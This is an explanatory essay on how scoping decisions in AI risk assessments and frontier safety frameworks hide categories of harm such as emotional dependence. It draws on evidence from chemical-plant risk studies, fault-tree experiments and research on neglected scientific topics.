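# How scoping choices in AI risk assessments hide whole categories of harm

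## What scoping is and where it enters an AI risk assessment

A risk assessment is an organised attempt to work out what could go wrong with an activity, how likely and how serious that would be, and whether the people in charge should accept the risk. Engineers developed the modern form for nuclear reactors, aircraft and chemical plants. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have published policies for assessing their own products in a similar way.

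Scoping is the first step of every AI risk assessment. Before measuring anything, the assessors decide which harms to look for, in which system, affecting whom and over what period. These decisions define the assessment's scope. For an AI model, the scope might be "help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, from this model, in the year after release".

Later steps in a risk assessment seldom correct a bad scope. A team that misjudges the chance of a cyberattack may discover the error when it runs a better test, but if it never considered emotional dependence on a chatbot, it has no estimate of that risk to correct.

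### The steps and what each hands on

*Risk management* (ISO, 2018), better known as ISO 31000, is an international template for the process. In the standard, "risk assessment" means only identification, analysis and evaluation, with scoping before them and treatment after. In everyday use, the term covers all five steps.

During scoping, the organisation sets its objectives, the time and place it will consider, its tools and resources, and any "specific inclusions and exclusions". It also sets its risk criteria, meaning the amount and type of risk it is willing to take. In hazard identification, it searches within that scope and lists the hazards it finds. In analysis, it estimates how likely each listed hazard is and what would follow, which gives a level of risk. In evaluation, it compares that level with its criteria and decides whether to act. Treatment can mean removing the source of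 the risk, making the event less likely or less damaging, insuring against it, or knowingly accepting it. The organisation then checks whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Suppose a company scopes the assessment of a new model around misuse by criminals. Identification may then list two risks, help with malware and help with a pathogen. Analysis produces test scores for both, evaluation compares the scores with a limit, and treatment adds a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Nobody has a reason to ask about a lonely user who talks to the model every night, because that user is not misusing it.

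ISO describes the process as iterative in practice, calls for monitoring at every stage, and advises assessors to consider their own biases, assumptions and beliefs when they identify risks. But it names five decisions that can result from evaluation: do nothing further, consider treatment, analyse the risk further, maintain existing controls, or reconsider objectives. The first four deal with risks already on the list, and only the last might reopen the scope. Otherwise, a missing harm is added only if someone happens to notice it during monitoring.

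### Frames, categories and gaps

Assessors bring a frame, a shared view of what the problem is and what counts as an answer. Security specialists may frame an AI model as a tool for attackers and measure how much it helps them. A clinical psychologist might frame the same model as a companion and want to know how its users are doing after six months.

A harm category is a class of harm, such as cyberattack, that an assessment treats as one item. Categories vary in breadth, and a broad one can hide gaps within it. For example, a company that has tested only whether its model writes malware may still mark "cyber" as covered.

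Coverage is the share of harm categories on a given list, called the reference list, that an assessment examines. If a reference list has ten categories and a company has tested its model for four of them, coverage is 40%. The same testing covers 20% of a list of twenty that includes those four. A coverage figure therefore means little without its reference list. It also doesn't reflect how thorough the testing was, because a single weak test counts as much as a year of careful study.

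A risk assessment can leave out a category of harm by exclusion or by omission. An exclusion is a category that the assessors considered and set aside, with or without a stated reason. For example, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) covers only catastrophic misuse and parts of the risk of losing control of AI, and states in a footnote that labour displacement and algorithmic bias are out of scope. An omission is a category that nobody considered. For instance, a developer might test a coding agent alone in a sealed environment without anyone on the team wondering what fifty copies would do on one customer's network. Outside readers can't tell an omission from an unstated exclusion, because the published results mention neither.

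### Three kinds of doubt

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compares seven teams' analyses of one ammonia store and divides the uncertainty in risk analyses into three types: parameter, modelling and completeness uncertainty.

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers that go into a risk assessment, such as whether an AI model succeeds at a given step of a cyberattack 20% or 40% of the time.

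Model uncertainty is doubt about how the risk model (not the AI) combines the numbers. For example, an attack might have two steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The whole attack succeeds 25% of the time if the steps are independent, but 50% of the time if an AI that manages the first step always manages the second. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models of AI risk assume independence, although AI capabilities tend to rise together.

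Completeness uncertainty is doubt about whether the analysis includes everything that matters. Lauridsen and colleagues treat it as a special case of model uncertainty, and they found the two so hard to separate in practice that they thought the distinction mainly academic. The distinction still matters for a study of scoping because the remedies differ. More data will narrow the uncertainty about a parameter, and a rival model will expose flaws in a model's structure, but neither will necessarily reveal a harm that all the analysts left out. Lauridsen and colleagues also observe that analysts can hardly quantify completeness uncertainty and can only describe it by listing what each analysis contains. They say its causes include practical constraints and the choice of boundaries, which is scoping.

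Scoping errors tend to make risk estimates too low. A wrong parameter can push an estimate up or down, but leaving a harm out of a sum can only make the sum smaller. At the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper, 22 experts in AI safety, security and risk modelling likewise concluded that many current methods in their field may in effect give lower bounds on risk.

### A worked example

Suppose a company assesses a model for two harms, A and B, and correctly estimates their chances over the coming year at 1% and 0.5%. The assessment leaves out a third harm, C, which has a 2% chance over the same period. All three harms are equally bad. The company then adds safeguards that halve the chances of A and B but do nothing about C.

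| | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Harm A (listed) | 1% | 0.5% |
| Harm B (listed) | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Harm C (unlisted) | 2% | 2% |
| Total the company reports | 1.5% | 0.75% |
| Actual total | 3.5% | 2.75% |

(Adding the chances slightly overstates the probability that at least one harm occurs. If the three are independent, the true starting figure is 3.47%, so the shortcut does no damage here.)

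The company reports that it has halved the risk, but the actual risk has fallen from about 3.5% to 2.75%, a cut of 21%. The actual cut equals the reported cut multiplied by the share of the total risk that was on the list, which in this case is 1/2 × 1.5/3.5. Even if the company eliminated A and B, the remaining 2% would exceed the 1.5% it first reported. If its limit for release were 1%, the model would pass because the reported risk is 0.75%, even though the actual risk is nearly three times the limit.

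Measuring A and B better would change none of this, because the company's figures for them are already correct. The company can still use those figures to compare safeguards, and would correctly conclude that halving A is worth twice as much as halving B. Jackson and colleagues similarly think lower-bound estimates remain useful for comparing interventions and finding the main pathways to harm, but are much less suitable for setting thresholds and assuring safety.

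### From a company's framework to its system card

In 2026, risk assessment of an advanced AI model begins with the developer's frontier safety framework, its published policy on how it identifies, tests for and limits severe risks. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023 and that eleven other companies have followed. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now build on these frameworks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a further framework that relates its existing practices to the Californian and European rules.

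*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lays out the process in detail. Companies can sign this European code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs say they drafted the chapter assuming that it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. Restricting the chapter to the most advanced models is already a scoping decision, because it leaves out any harm that arises only from less advanced ones.

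Before release, a signatory to the code identifies the risks, analyses each one and judges whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. The code specifies some risks in advance, including large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control. The signatory compiles the rest from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on a set of examples that includes public mental health, discrimination and the concentration of power.

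The list of risks is the first place where an assessment can omit a harm, even one that someone has already thought of. To count as "systemic", a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. A company could consider emotional dependence under public mental health, then exclude it by arguing that smaller models cause it too.

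From then on, work proceeds risk by risk. Samwald and colleagues call for scenarios, tests, estimates and acceptance criteria for each identified risk. They also require open-ended testing to catch unexpected behaviour, but only as part of analysing risks already identified. Companies do have opportunities to revisit the list, because the code requires them to take account of serious incidents, near misses and monitoring after release, and to reassess their frameworks at least every twelve months. It is uncertain how much companies will use these opportunities. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve company frameworks, and most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

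Thresholds turn test results into decisions. Stelling and colleagues describe the ideal as an if-then rule: if a measured sign of danger reaches a set level, the safeguards must reach a set level too. The first half of this rule can work quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that a few days of internal tests on a forthcoming model, Astra, together with expert assessments, had left it unable to rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI had a threshold and a set of tests for cyberattack, but when a harm category lacks them, testers have no threshold crossing to report.

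The tests themselves bring in the second point of loss, the unit that the assessors examine. Most tests put tasks to a model and score what comes back. Many harms exist only in something larger:

- in a user, who comes to depend on the model over months;
- in a group of AI agents, which may collude or get in each other's way;
- in a society, where many small changes add up, as with jobs.

Samwald and colleagues limit the safety chapter to models, though they want companies to consider any surrounding software they can reasonably foresee. They also list collusion between AI systems as a possible source of risk. A company that tests one copy of a model at a time can therefore list collusion as a risk without examining it. Studies that compare people working with and without a model's help include the user, but only for the task being studied.

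Scoping enters at a third point, the choice of time period. The yearly review of a framework covers expected development and use over the next 12 months, and the report on a model describes plans for the next six. A harm that builds up over five years of daily use may not appear in either. Monitoring after release continues for as long as the model is on the market, so it is more likely to detect such a harm, provided someone has decided to monitor for it.

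Finally, an assessment counts harm to some people and not others. The EU definition requires an effect on the Union market, so harm that falls wholly on people elsewhere does not qualify. The code lists consultation with affected people, including vulnerable groups, as one of eight research methods, and a company may choose others. California's law sets a threshold for the size of the event, which Jackson and colleagues summarize as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Lesser harm spread over millions of people can fall below such a threshold.

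The process ends with the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and their results. European signatories must also give the EU's AI Office a fuller report that describes how they identified the risks. Anthropic writes separate risk reports, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on their scope and on external review. The harms that scoping excluded are already missing by this stage, and the danger is that nobody notices. A card that lists the tests a company ran does not show which tests it never considered, so readers need their own reference list to compare it against.

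### When leaving a harm out is reasonable

No assessment can examine everything, and a team that tried would examine most things badly. Jackson and colleagues point out that the range of possible AI risks is so wide that any modeller must pick a narrow subset, and that there is no objective test for whether the subset is large enough.

Some assessors give reasons for the scope they choose. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI treats a capability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns, Stoneham et al., 2025) argues that safety engineers, who traditionally deal with physical harm, should also consider psychological harm when they assess AI. It would leave out systemic harms, which AI can reinforce across a society, because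 present safety methods cannot solve the practical problems they pose.

One objection to both arguments is that lacking a good way to measure a harm does not make it smaller. But critics can raise this objection only because the authors stated their reasons, and a company with a fixed budget may still be right to spend it on harms that tests can measure.

An exclusion causes problems when it is hidden, so that people relying on the result cannot tell what is missing, or when it is mistaken, because the harm is larger or easier to study than the assessors supposed. An omission is always hidden at first, even from the assessors. In the invented example, a company that had knowingly excluded C could have reported the same 1.5% and noted that C might be larger than A and B combined. Readers would then have known to treat the figure as a minimum.

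## Why the first assessors and their framing may decide what gets studied

Omissions could be random. One team would overlook emotional dependence, another would overlook collusion between AI agents, and over the years each would fill the other's gaps. A more worrying possibility is that assessors with the same training miss the same kinds of harm, and that everyone who builds on their work goes on missing them. The argument for this has five steps:

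1. Each discipline has methods that suit some harms better than others.
2. The people present at the start write the first list of harms, and they list what they know how to study.
3. Managers and funders use the list to allocate money, data and staff.
4. Later findings therefore fall mostly within the list.
5. A harm that nobody listed produces no evidence that it is missing, so nobody corrects the list.

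The conclusion needs all five steps, and each of them can fail.

### How three disciplines define an AI harm

Which discipline came first matters only if disciplines disagree about what a harm is. *Beyond Templates* (De Miguel Velazquez, 2025), a proposal for a study of AI practitioners, compares three fields that do disagree.

People in AI and technology ethics, who in this account use mostly engineering methods, treat harm as a technical failure, a bias or an unfair result. They assume they can measure it, often in the model alone, with benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) or red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). Researchers in human-computer interaction see harm as something a person experiences in a particular situation, so they observe users or design systems with them. Scholars of science and technology studies, who examine how technology and society shape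 each other, think power and public argument help determine which bad outcomes count as harms. They analyse how people talk about a technology and spend long periods among those who live with it.

An engineer can test a medical chatbot by setting it an exam and marking the answers. But De Miguel Velazquez cites evidence that a model with an almost perfect exam score can become less accurate when ordinary people consult it. A user study can reveal that drop, but the exam can't because no patient takes part in it. A sociologist might ask whether a clinic had cut its nursing staff because of the chatbot, which neither method would show.

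These are only tendencies, and an engineer can learn to run a user study. If teams borrow methods easily, the first step of the argument fails. Training is also only one influence on what people count as harm. While teaching AI ethics at an AI organisation, De Miguel Velazquez heard some practitioners stress artificial general intelligence and competition with China, and others stress bias and overreliance. The proposal suggests that personal experience, employers and news coverage all play a part.

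### The framing trap

Computer scientists learn to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and to ignore everything else. This lets them use the same code to sort loan applicants or job applicants, but it can also narrow the scope of an assessment. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that this habit leads researchers into a "framing trap", in which they want a social result, such as fairness, but model only part of the system that produces it. They draw the boundary around the software and leave out the people and institutions using it.

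The paper compares three places to draw the boundary. In the "algorithmic frame", researchers ask only how well a model's outputs match the labels in its data, and they cannot define fairness. In the "data frame", they also question the data and may correct for differences between groups. In the "sociotechnical frame", they include the people who act on the outputs.

Some American courts use software to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing. Its developers might guarantee that, at given thresholds, racial disparity in treatment stays below a set level. But a judge decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention. Suppose the software recommends detaining 30 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. If judges follow every recommendation for one group but release 10 of the 30 in the other, they detain 30 people from the first group and 20 from the second,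 a disparity that a test of the software alone would miss.

Selbst and colleagues recommend including at least one social element, such as the judge, along with the technical ones. They concede that including everyone who deals with the software would destroy the benefits of abstraction, and they ask researchers to state which parts they examined. So a study falls into the trap only when it leaves out something that changes the answer, as the judge does.

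An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University finds a similar narrowing in AI safety. Developers first suppose that a model has a dangerous capability, then trace how that capability could lead to harm. The essay recommends starting from harms in the world and working back, because many harms arise from how a model, its users and institutions interact.

### From a team's habits to an organisation's list

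Because people change jobs, their habits can decide what an organisation studies for years only if something preserves those habits. One thing that could do this is the organisational frame, an idea the sociologist Lynn Eden developed in a history of American nuclear war planners, who predicted damage from blast but not from fire. *Response to My Critics* (Eden, 2006) explains the idea, and *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire* (Hughes, 2006) quotes the definition. A frame determines "what counts as problems, how problems are represented", which strategies people use and what an acceptable solution looks like.

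Eden's frames concern which problems an organisation takes up at all. Psychologists use the word "frame" differently, to describe how wording affects people's choices between options they already have. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's experiments, people choose differently depending on whether they hear the same outcome as a survival rate or a death rate.

Eden combines frames with path dependence, the idea that past choices shape later ones by influencing how people understand new situations and by changing the surroundings in which they decide. Hughes's example is the 110-volt electricity supply, which Thomas Edison established almost by chance and Americans still use. An AI company could get stuck in the same way. Suppose its first safety team consists of security specialists, who write hacking tests, build a secure network to run them on and hire people to maintain it. When the next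 model arrives, the company can extend those tests in a week, but a study of lonely users would take a year to set up, so it might never happen even if nobody decides against it.

Eden's account also complicates the argument. In it, an organisation's history and goals determine whom it recruits, so the assessors' disciplines are partly a result of both. A company founded to prevent catastrophes hires people who study catastrophes. If it later hired ten psychologists without changing its goals, they might study how criminals manipulate victims with AI. The first assessors matter in their own right only if they influence the list in ways that the goals that got them hired don't already explain.

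### Whether researchers follow the list

A list can steer research only if funders and researchers pay attention to it, and sometimes they don't. In 2006, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) named thirteen widely produced chemicals as high priorities for research. Grandjean, Eriksen and colleagues (2011), in *The Matthew effect in environmental science publication*, counted how often articles published in 78 journals between 2000 and 2009 dealt with individual chemicals. Copper had 9,573 links to articles, while the thirteen priority chemicals together had 352, and several had none. Together, the thirteen had about 36 links a year before the EPA published its list and 39 a year afterwards, although interest in one of them, triclocarban, rose sharply.

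An AI company's list should have more influence than the EPA's, because managers write it for their own staff and can make a model's release depend on it. But university researchers may ignore the company's list just as they ignored the EPA's, which could help because they would remain free to study what the company left out.

There is stronger evidence that researchers keep studying what they have already studied. Grandjean and colleagues found that the ranking of the twenty most-studied chemicals barely changed over the decade. In genetics, *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) reports that the 16% of human genes described by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. Even within families of closely related genes, the first member has more publications than the second, which suggests that a head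 start matters in itself, apart from any tendency to find the important genes first.

### Whether an unlisted harm leaves any trace

The last step of the argument is the most important, because without it omissions from the list would eventually be corrected. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) examines research that campaigners and other outside groups think is worth doing but that nobody has funded or finished. Undone science differs slightly from an omission because someone has noticed the gap, but the two can overlap, as when residents near a refinery have noticed a harm that the regulator never considered.

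Frickel and colleagues describe such a case. People beside chemical plants in Louisiana suspected that the plants' emissions were making them ill. To get a broad picture of air quality, regulators sampled for 24 hours every sixth day, and the state's limits applied to averages over eight hours or a year. If a pollutant stayed at 1 unit all day except for fifteen minutes at 100, the 24-hour average would be about 2, and on five days out of six regulators would take no sample.

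The residents used cheap air samplers, known as buckets, that collect air for a few minutes. After a 2001 sample near one refinery, activists announced that benzene had reached 29 times the legal limit. State experts rejected such comparisons because a few minutes of air cannot show a breach of an eight-hour limit. They were right about that, but relying on long averages also kept them from asking whether short peaks make people ill. When Shell began its own monitoring in one of these towns in 2002, it also looked at long-term averages. The official method hid the peaks, but the residents found them anyway, and using the regulators' own laboratory analysis gave their results some credibility.

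US regulation of pesticides that harm bees is a closer example of the argument's last step. *Ignorance loops* reports that, until 2016, the EPA required companies to measure only acute toxicity to species that a pesticide was not meant to kill. Many pesticides that weaken bees without killing them outright therefore carried no bee warning. California regulators usually investigated bee deaths only when a pesticide with the warning had caused them, so they collected no data on the rest. Beekeepers grew frustrated and had less reason to report their losses, which left regulators with even less evidence.

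Other scientists did have evidence. *Disappearing Bees and Reluctant Regulators*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes laboratory studies in which researchers fed bees small doses of newer insecticides, comparable to those in the pollen and nectar of treated crops. The bees learned and remembered less well and died sooner.

Researchers can also find evidence about a neglected subject and then leave it out when they write up their results. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, examined 148 studies that measured gene activity across the whole genome. Together, the studies found changes in 18,295 genes, but their titles and abstracts mentioned only 161, most of them already well known.

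The last step should therefore claim only that an unlisted harm leaves less evidence than a listed one, and that this evidence is less likely to reach the people who keep the list. A narrow test, such as a hacking exercise, will produce no evidence about lonely users. A broad source, such as a company's log of complaints, may contain a lot of it, but somebody has to recognise it and pass it on.

Cocito, Marquenie and De Hert (2024), in *Risk, Harm and Damage as Preset Rational Categories in AI Literature*, give a philosophical reason to expect this. They draw on John Dewey, who held that inquiry begins with a vague sense that something is wrong and that people who fix their concepts too early can overlook what is decisive. The three legal scholars propose that AI assessors begin with people's experience and unease. This might catch harms that no category covers, but testers cannot work out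 what to measure from unease alone, and they would not have the budget to study everything that unsettles someone.

### Rival explanations

The same gaps could appear even if the assessors' training had no influence. De Miguel Velazquez reports that 69% of real-world AI harms in an earlier study arose in interactions between people and AI, while fewer than 10% of safety evaluations examined those interactions. This mismatch is consistent with the argument about first assessors, but it is equally consistent with every rival explanation.

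A company may prefer not to look for harms that would reduce its sales or create legal liability once known. Incentives can also work through a discipline's habits. *Ignorance and industry* (2015) argues that the accepted norms of toxicology help the agricultural chemicals maker Bayer keep the effects of its products on bees uncertain. Following "Good Laboratory Practice" may leave subtle, long-term and combined effects unexamined, so the company can follow the rules in good faith and still benefit from these gaps.

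Activists and social taboos, as well as businesses, can put pressure on researchers. Some of the 41 American academics interviewed for one of the studies in Frickel and colleagues' paper avoided research on primates because they feared animal rights activists. Others avoided trials that would teach alcoholics to drink in moderation, because many Americans consider that goal taboo.

It is easy to infer the wrong incentive from behaviour. Richardson and colleagues found that papers on less-studied genes tend to receive more citations, although one might guess that geneticists neglect these genes because they expect fewer. For genome-wide studies, they found no significant difference. Eden looked for signs that nuclear planners ignored fire because it was too horrible to contemplate or because they feared the public's reaction, as Hughes suggests they may have. She found none among the people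 doing the calculations, though she allows that their superiors might have felt differently.

Assessors of any background may study what they can measure cheaply. The ten most-studied chemicals in Grandjean and colleagues' count are all metals or metalloids, and laboratories can measure metals cheaply with a common instrument. Stoeger and colleagues predicted how much scientists had published on each gene from 430 physical, chemical and biological properties, many of which affect how easy a gene is to study. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual numbers of publications was 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. Adding the year of the first publication on each gene raised the correlation to 0.75, so when a gene was first studied seems to matter as well as how easy it is to study.

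This rival explanation is hard to separate from the argument about disciplines, because how hard something is to measure depends partly on who is measuring it. A six-month study of chatbot users takes six months whoever runs it, but designing good interviews is hard mainly for people who have never learned how. Only the second kind of difficulty supports the view that training matters.

Assessors may have left the gaps deliberately, to concentrate on harms that are worse or more tractable. OpenAI, for example, requires that a danger be measurable, so ease of measurement can also influence deliberate choices about what to assess.

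But triage cannot explain why some harms are left out, since nobody can rank a harm nobody has thought of. Triage also takes place within a frame. In the 1990s, North American regulators assessed chemicals containing chlorine one at a time. Critics replied that there were tens of thousands of them, perhaps more, and that no agency could test them all. Frickel and colleagues call this "undoable science". The critics wanted regulators to presume that the whole class was dangerous. Carefully choosing which chemical to test next would never have led an official to consider that.

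### Whether the argument can be refuted

If the argument is right, the harms missing from an assessment should be the ones that the assessors' methods are poorly suited to studying. This prediction could be wrong, unlike the claim that assessments are incomplete, which is true of any finite list, so we learn nothing about the assessors from it.

Researchers could test this argument by listing harms in advance, perhaps from incident reports, and recording which methods would detect each one. They would then give teams with different training the same system to assess, with the same budget and deadline. If all the teams missed the same harms, or if the harms each team missed were unrelated to its training, the argument would be wrong. If the teams differed only over trivial harms, the argument would be true but unimportant.

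The test also needs independent evidence that a missing harm is real, because a complaint is not proof. Frickel and colleagues found that some breast cancer campaigners thought environmental causes were badly neglected, but most supported mainstream researchers' priorities. Eden faced the same difficulty in writing her history. One critic, Hugh Gusterson, thought she should have stayed neutral between the scientists who considered fire damage predictable and those who did not. Eden had tried to, but she came to believe that the first group was right and wrote the book on that basis. Her claim that the planners overlooked something could therefore turn out to be false if those scientists were wrong about the physics.

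### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Harms most likely to be missing | What should bring them in | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assessors' training | Those that need methods the team lacks | People from other fields with a say over the list | More money for the same team |
| Path dependence | Those that came to notice after the first list | A fresh start, or a crisis that forces one | Replacing individual staff |
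| Commercial and legal incentives | Those that would cost sales or create liability | Independent assessors, or new legal duties | New specialists under the same incentives |
| Ease of measurement | Those that are slow or costly for anyone to study | A cheaper method | Changing who is on the team |
| Deliberate triage | Those that rank low on the assessors' criteria | A bigger budget, or evidence that the harm is worse than they thought | New specialists who bring no new evidence |

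Triage should also leave a paper trail. If the assessors really considered a harm, their notes should mention it before it reaches the news.

Emotional dependence on chatbots is a poor test case because several explanations could account for its absence: it is slow to study, awkward for a company that profits from frequent use, and outside most engineers' training. A better case would be a harm whose absence only some of these explanations could account for. For instance, a chatbot might give correct medical advice in words that patients regularly misread. The harm could be severe, a company would gain by fixing it, and testing with twenty users might reveal it in an afternoon. If a new company's engineers missed this harm and human-computer interaction researchers with the same employer and budget found it, training would be the most likely explanation.

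## Experiments with incomplete lists and rival assessment teams

Researchers cannot directly observe an assessor failing to think of a harm, but they have studied such omissions indirectly in two ways. To test how people treat a list that someone else gives them, psychologists have drawn up a fairly full list of faults, removed part of it and checked whether readers allowed for the gap. Safety engineers have asked several teams to assess the same plant and compared what they wrote down, to see how much a list depends on who writes it.

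### A car that won't start

A fault tree is a branching diagram of the ways something can go wrong. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012; first published in 1978) examined what happens when some branches are missing. The full tree for a car that fails to start had seven main branches, the last being "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

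Some students saw the full tree, and others saw one of two pruned trees, each missing three main branches. Both pruned trees kept "all other problems", so a student who noticed the gap could put the missing causes there. The students' average answers per 100 failures were as follows.

| Branch | Full tree | Pruned tree A | Pruned tree B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery charge | 26.4 | 43.2 | removed |
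| Starting system | 19.5 | removed | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | removed | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | removed |
| Mischief or vandalism | 5.1 | removed | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| "All other problems" if readers had fully allowed for the gap | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

Readers of the full tree gave 39 cases to the three branches missing from tree A and about 8 to "all other problems". Readers of tree A should therefore have put about 47 cases under "all other problems", but they put 14 there. Readers of tree B should have put 61 there but put 23. The students moved only 16% of the missing cases into "all other problems" with tree A and 28% with tree B, and gave the rest to the branches they could see.

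Fischhoff and colleagues also tested garage mechanics, who were insensitive to the omissions too. The mechanics did better than the students but still raised their estimate for "all other problems" by only about half as much as they should have.

The 47 and the 61 come from other students' guesses, not from a record of breakdowns. This matters because the full tree may have its own bias. When the researchers split one branch into two, people assigned it more cases in total. Readers of the full tree may therefore have assigned too many cases to the six named branches because they saw them named. The experiment shows that people's estimates depend heavily on which branches they see, but it doesn't establish which group's estimates were more accurate.

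Both effects could distort how people read an AI risk assessment. If a company lists malware, phishing and network intrusion on three lines and puts all psychological harm on one, readers may think cyberattack is the larger danger before they see any results. If the company leaves psychological harm off the list, readers may hardly notice. The students had a line for "all other problems", which reminded them that the tree might be incomplete. If a company's table has no such line, readers have to consider that possibility unprompted.

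### Why readers overlook the gap

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underestimate causes missing from a fault tree. The availability explanation is that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and unlisted causes come to mind less easily. The ambiguity explanation is that people think of a missing cause but file it under a listed branch. The credibility explanation is that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes. To separate the three, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately recorded which causes people came up with by themselves.

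The 1978 figures hint that some causes fit more than one category. In tree B, which lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, the share for ignition rose from 14% to 34%, while the share for vandalism rose only from 5% to 7%. A student who thinks of a flat battery can easily call it a fault in the starting or ignition system, but is unlikely to call it vandalism. If some of the missing cases moved for this reason, those students hadn't forgotten the causes, and the 16% and 28% overstate how much students forgot.

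Credibility is different because trusting the list can be sensible. It is reasonable for a student to assume that a researcher's diagram includes the main reasons cars don't start, and for an official to assume that an AI company has tested for the main dangers of its model. Those assumptions are wrong when the list's author had a narrower aim than the reader supposes.

Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If the cause is availability, assessors should write their own list of harms before they see anyone else's. If it is ambiguity, the list's author can define each category tightly enough that readers can see which harms don't fit. If it is misplaced trust, the author can state what the list was for and which harms it excludes, though this won't reveal harms the author overlooked.

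In Ofir's *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but they still didn't adjust fully for the missing branches. The results for the mechanics were similar, even though mechanics see many cars that won't start and usually find out why. AI assessors have had much less chance to learn what a short list is missing, because the systems they work with may be only a few months old and some of the harms they worry about have never happened.

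Researchers could run the same experiment with AI risks. One group of officials might see all five broad types of risk in the European code of practice, while another group sees only three of them plus "other". Both groups would then divide 100 serious incidents among the types they saw. Researchers could compare the answers to measure how much a short list misleads its readers, but they could not use this method to find a type of harm missing from the full list, because they have to know about a type before they can remove it.

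### Seven teams and one ammonia store

Professional assessors usually write their own lists. ASSURANCE, a European project that ran from May 1998 to April 2001, had seven teams assess the same plant and let each look for hazards in its own way. The teams came from six countries and included a government safety regulator, a university and several research institutes. The plant was real and supplied a fertiliser factory. It held up to 15,000 tonnes of ammonia, a toxic gas, in a refrigerated tank and another 1,000 tonnes in ten pressurised tanks. Ships, trucks and a pipeline delivered the ammonia.

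The teams were to carry out their studies independently, according to the project's entry on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. But they shared a good deal of information. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) describe in *ASSURANCE* a single two-day site visit, a common set of documents and a long round of questions to the plant's staff. Where questions remained, the teams adopted common assumptions.

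The teams used three kinds of search method. Some started from a large release of ammonia and worked back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Others went through the equipment and asked what would happen if a valve stuck or pressure rose. A few divided the site into areas and applied checklists based on past accidents and earlier studies.

Lauridsen and colleagues found that the seven teams' accident scenarios differed substantially in detail, but that every team identified the most important hazardous events, the main ways in which the plant could poison its neighbours. Because the teams had different methods and national traditions, this is the best evidence in this section against the worry that an assessment's list depends mainly on who writes it.

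Lauridsen and colleagues note one limit of this finding in a footnote. They say it holds for the events that matter most for the calculated risk, and warn that it would be misleading if applied to accident prevention. The teams' techniques differed greatly in their ability to identify possible hazards and the measures that would prevent them. An AI developer needs results for both estimating risk and preventing accidents. Knowing that a model can break into a company's network may be enough to estimate the total risk of cyberattack, but to prevent the break-in, the developer also needs to know how the model would do it.

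A larger limit is that the project chose the category of harm in advance. The teams were looking for accidents likely to cause damage beyond the site boundary, and their main measures of risk counted deaths. The ship terminal stood on a river, but a spill that killed all the fish and no people would not have raised those figures. The exercise therefore tested whether teams find the same accidents within one category of harm, not whether they would have chosen the same categories.

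The project also set aside detailed analysis of human and managerial factors. Markert and colleagues had written that a risk analysis of a plant must consider skills, organisational culture and safety management, so the exclusion was deliberate. Lauridsen and colleagues use it to defend the single site visit, arguing that limited access to the plant should not have biased the comparison much because those factors were out of scope. That is reasonable for a study of calculation methods, but the exclusion means we can learn very little from the teams' agreement about risks such as a manager halving the maintenance staff.

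Finally, when deciding which scenarios to calculate, most teams first applied a rule that removed everything in the lowest class of consequences, however often it might happen. This could exclude a leak that gave one worker a sore throat every week. Such rules make teams' final lists look more alike, because every team drops the same sort of harm.

### How far the estimates differed

After finding their own hazards, the teams also assessed the same eleven accidents, all taken from one team's list. Their estimates of how often each would happen differed by a factor of up to about 10,000. For the rupture of one ten-inch pipe, the lowest estimate was once in 50 million years and the highest once in 2,500 years.

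Much of the difference came from what the teams had counted. One team considered 10 metres of the pipeline that fed the store, and another considered 1,000. If each metre is equally likely to break, that alone makes a hundredfold difference. Teams also disagreed about which causes to include and whether to count the valves. These were small-scale scoping decisions about a hazard that every team had listed.

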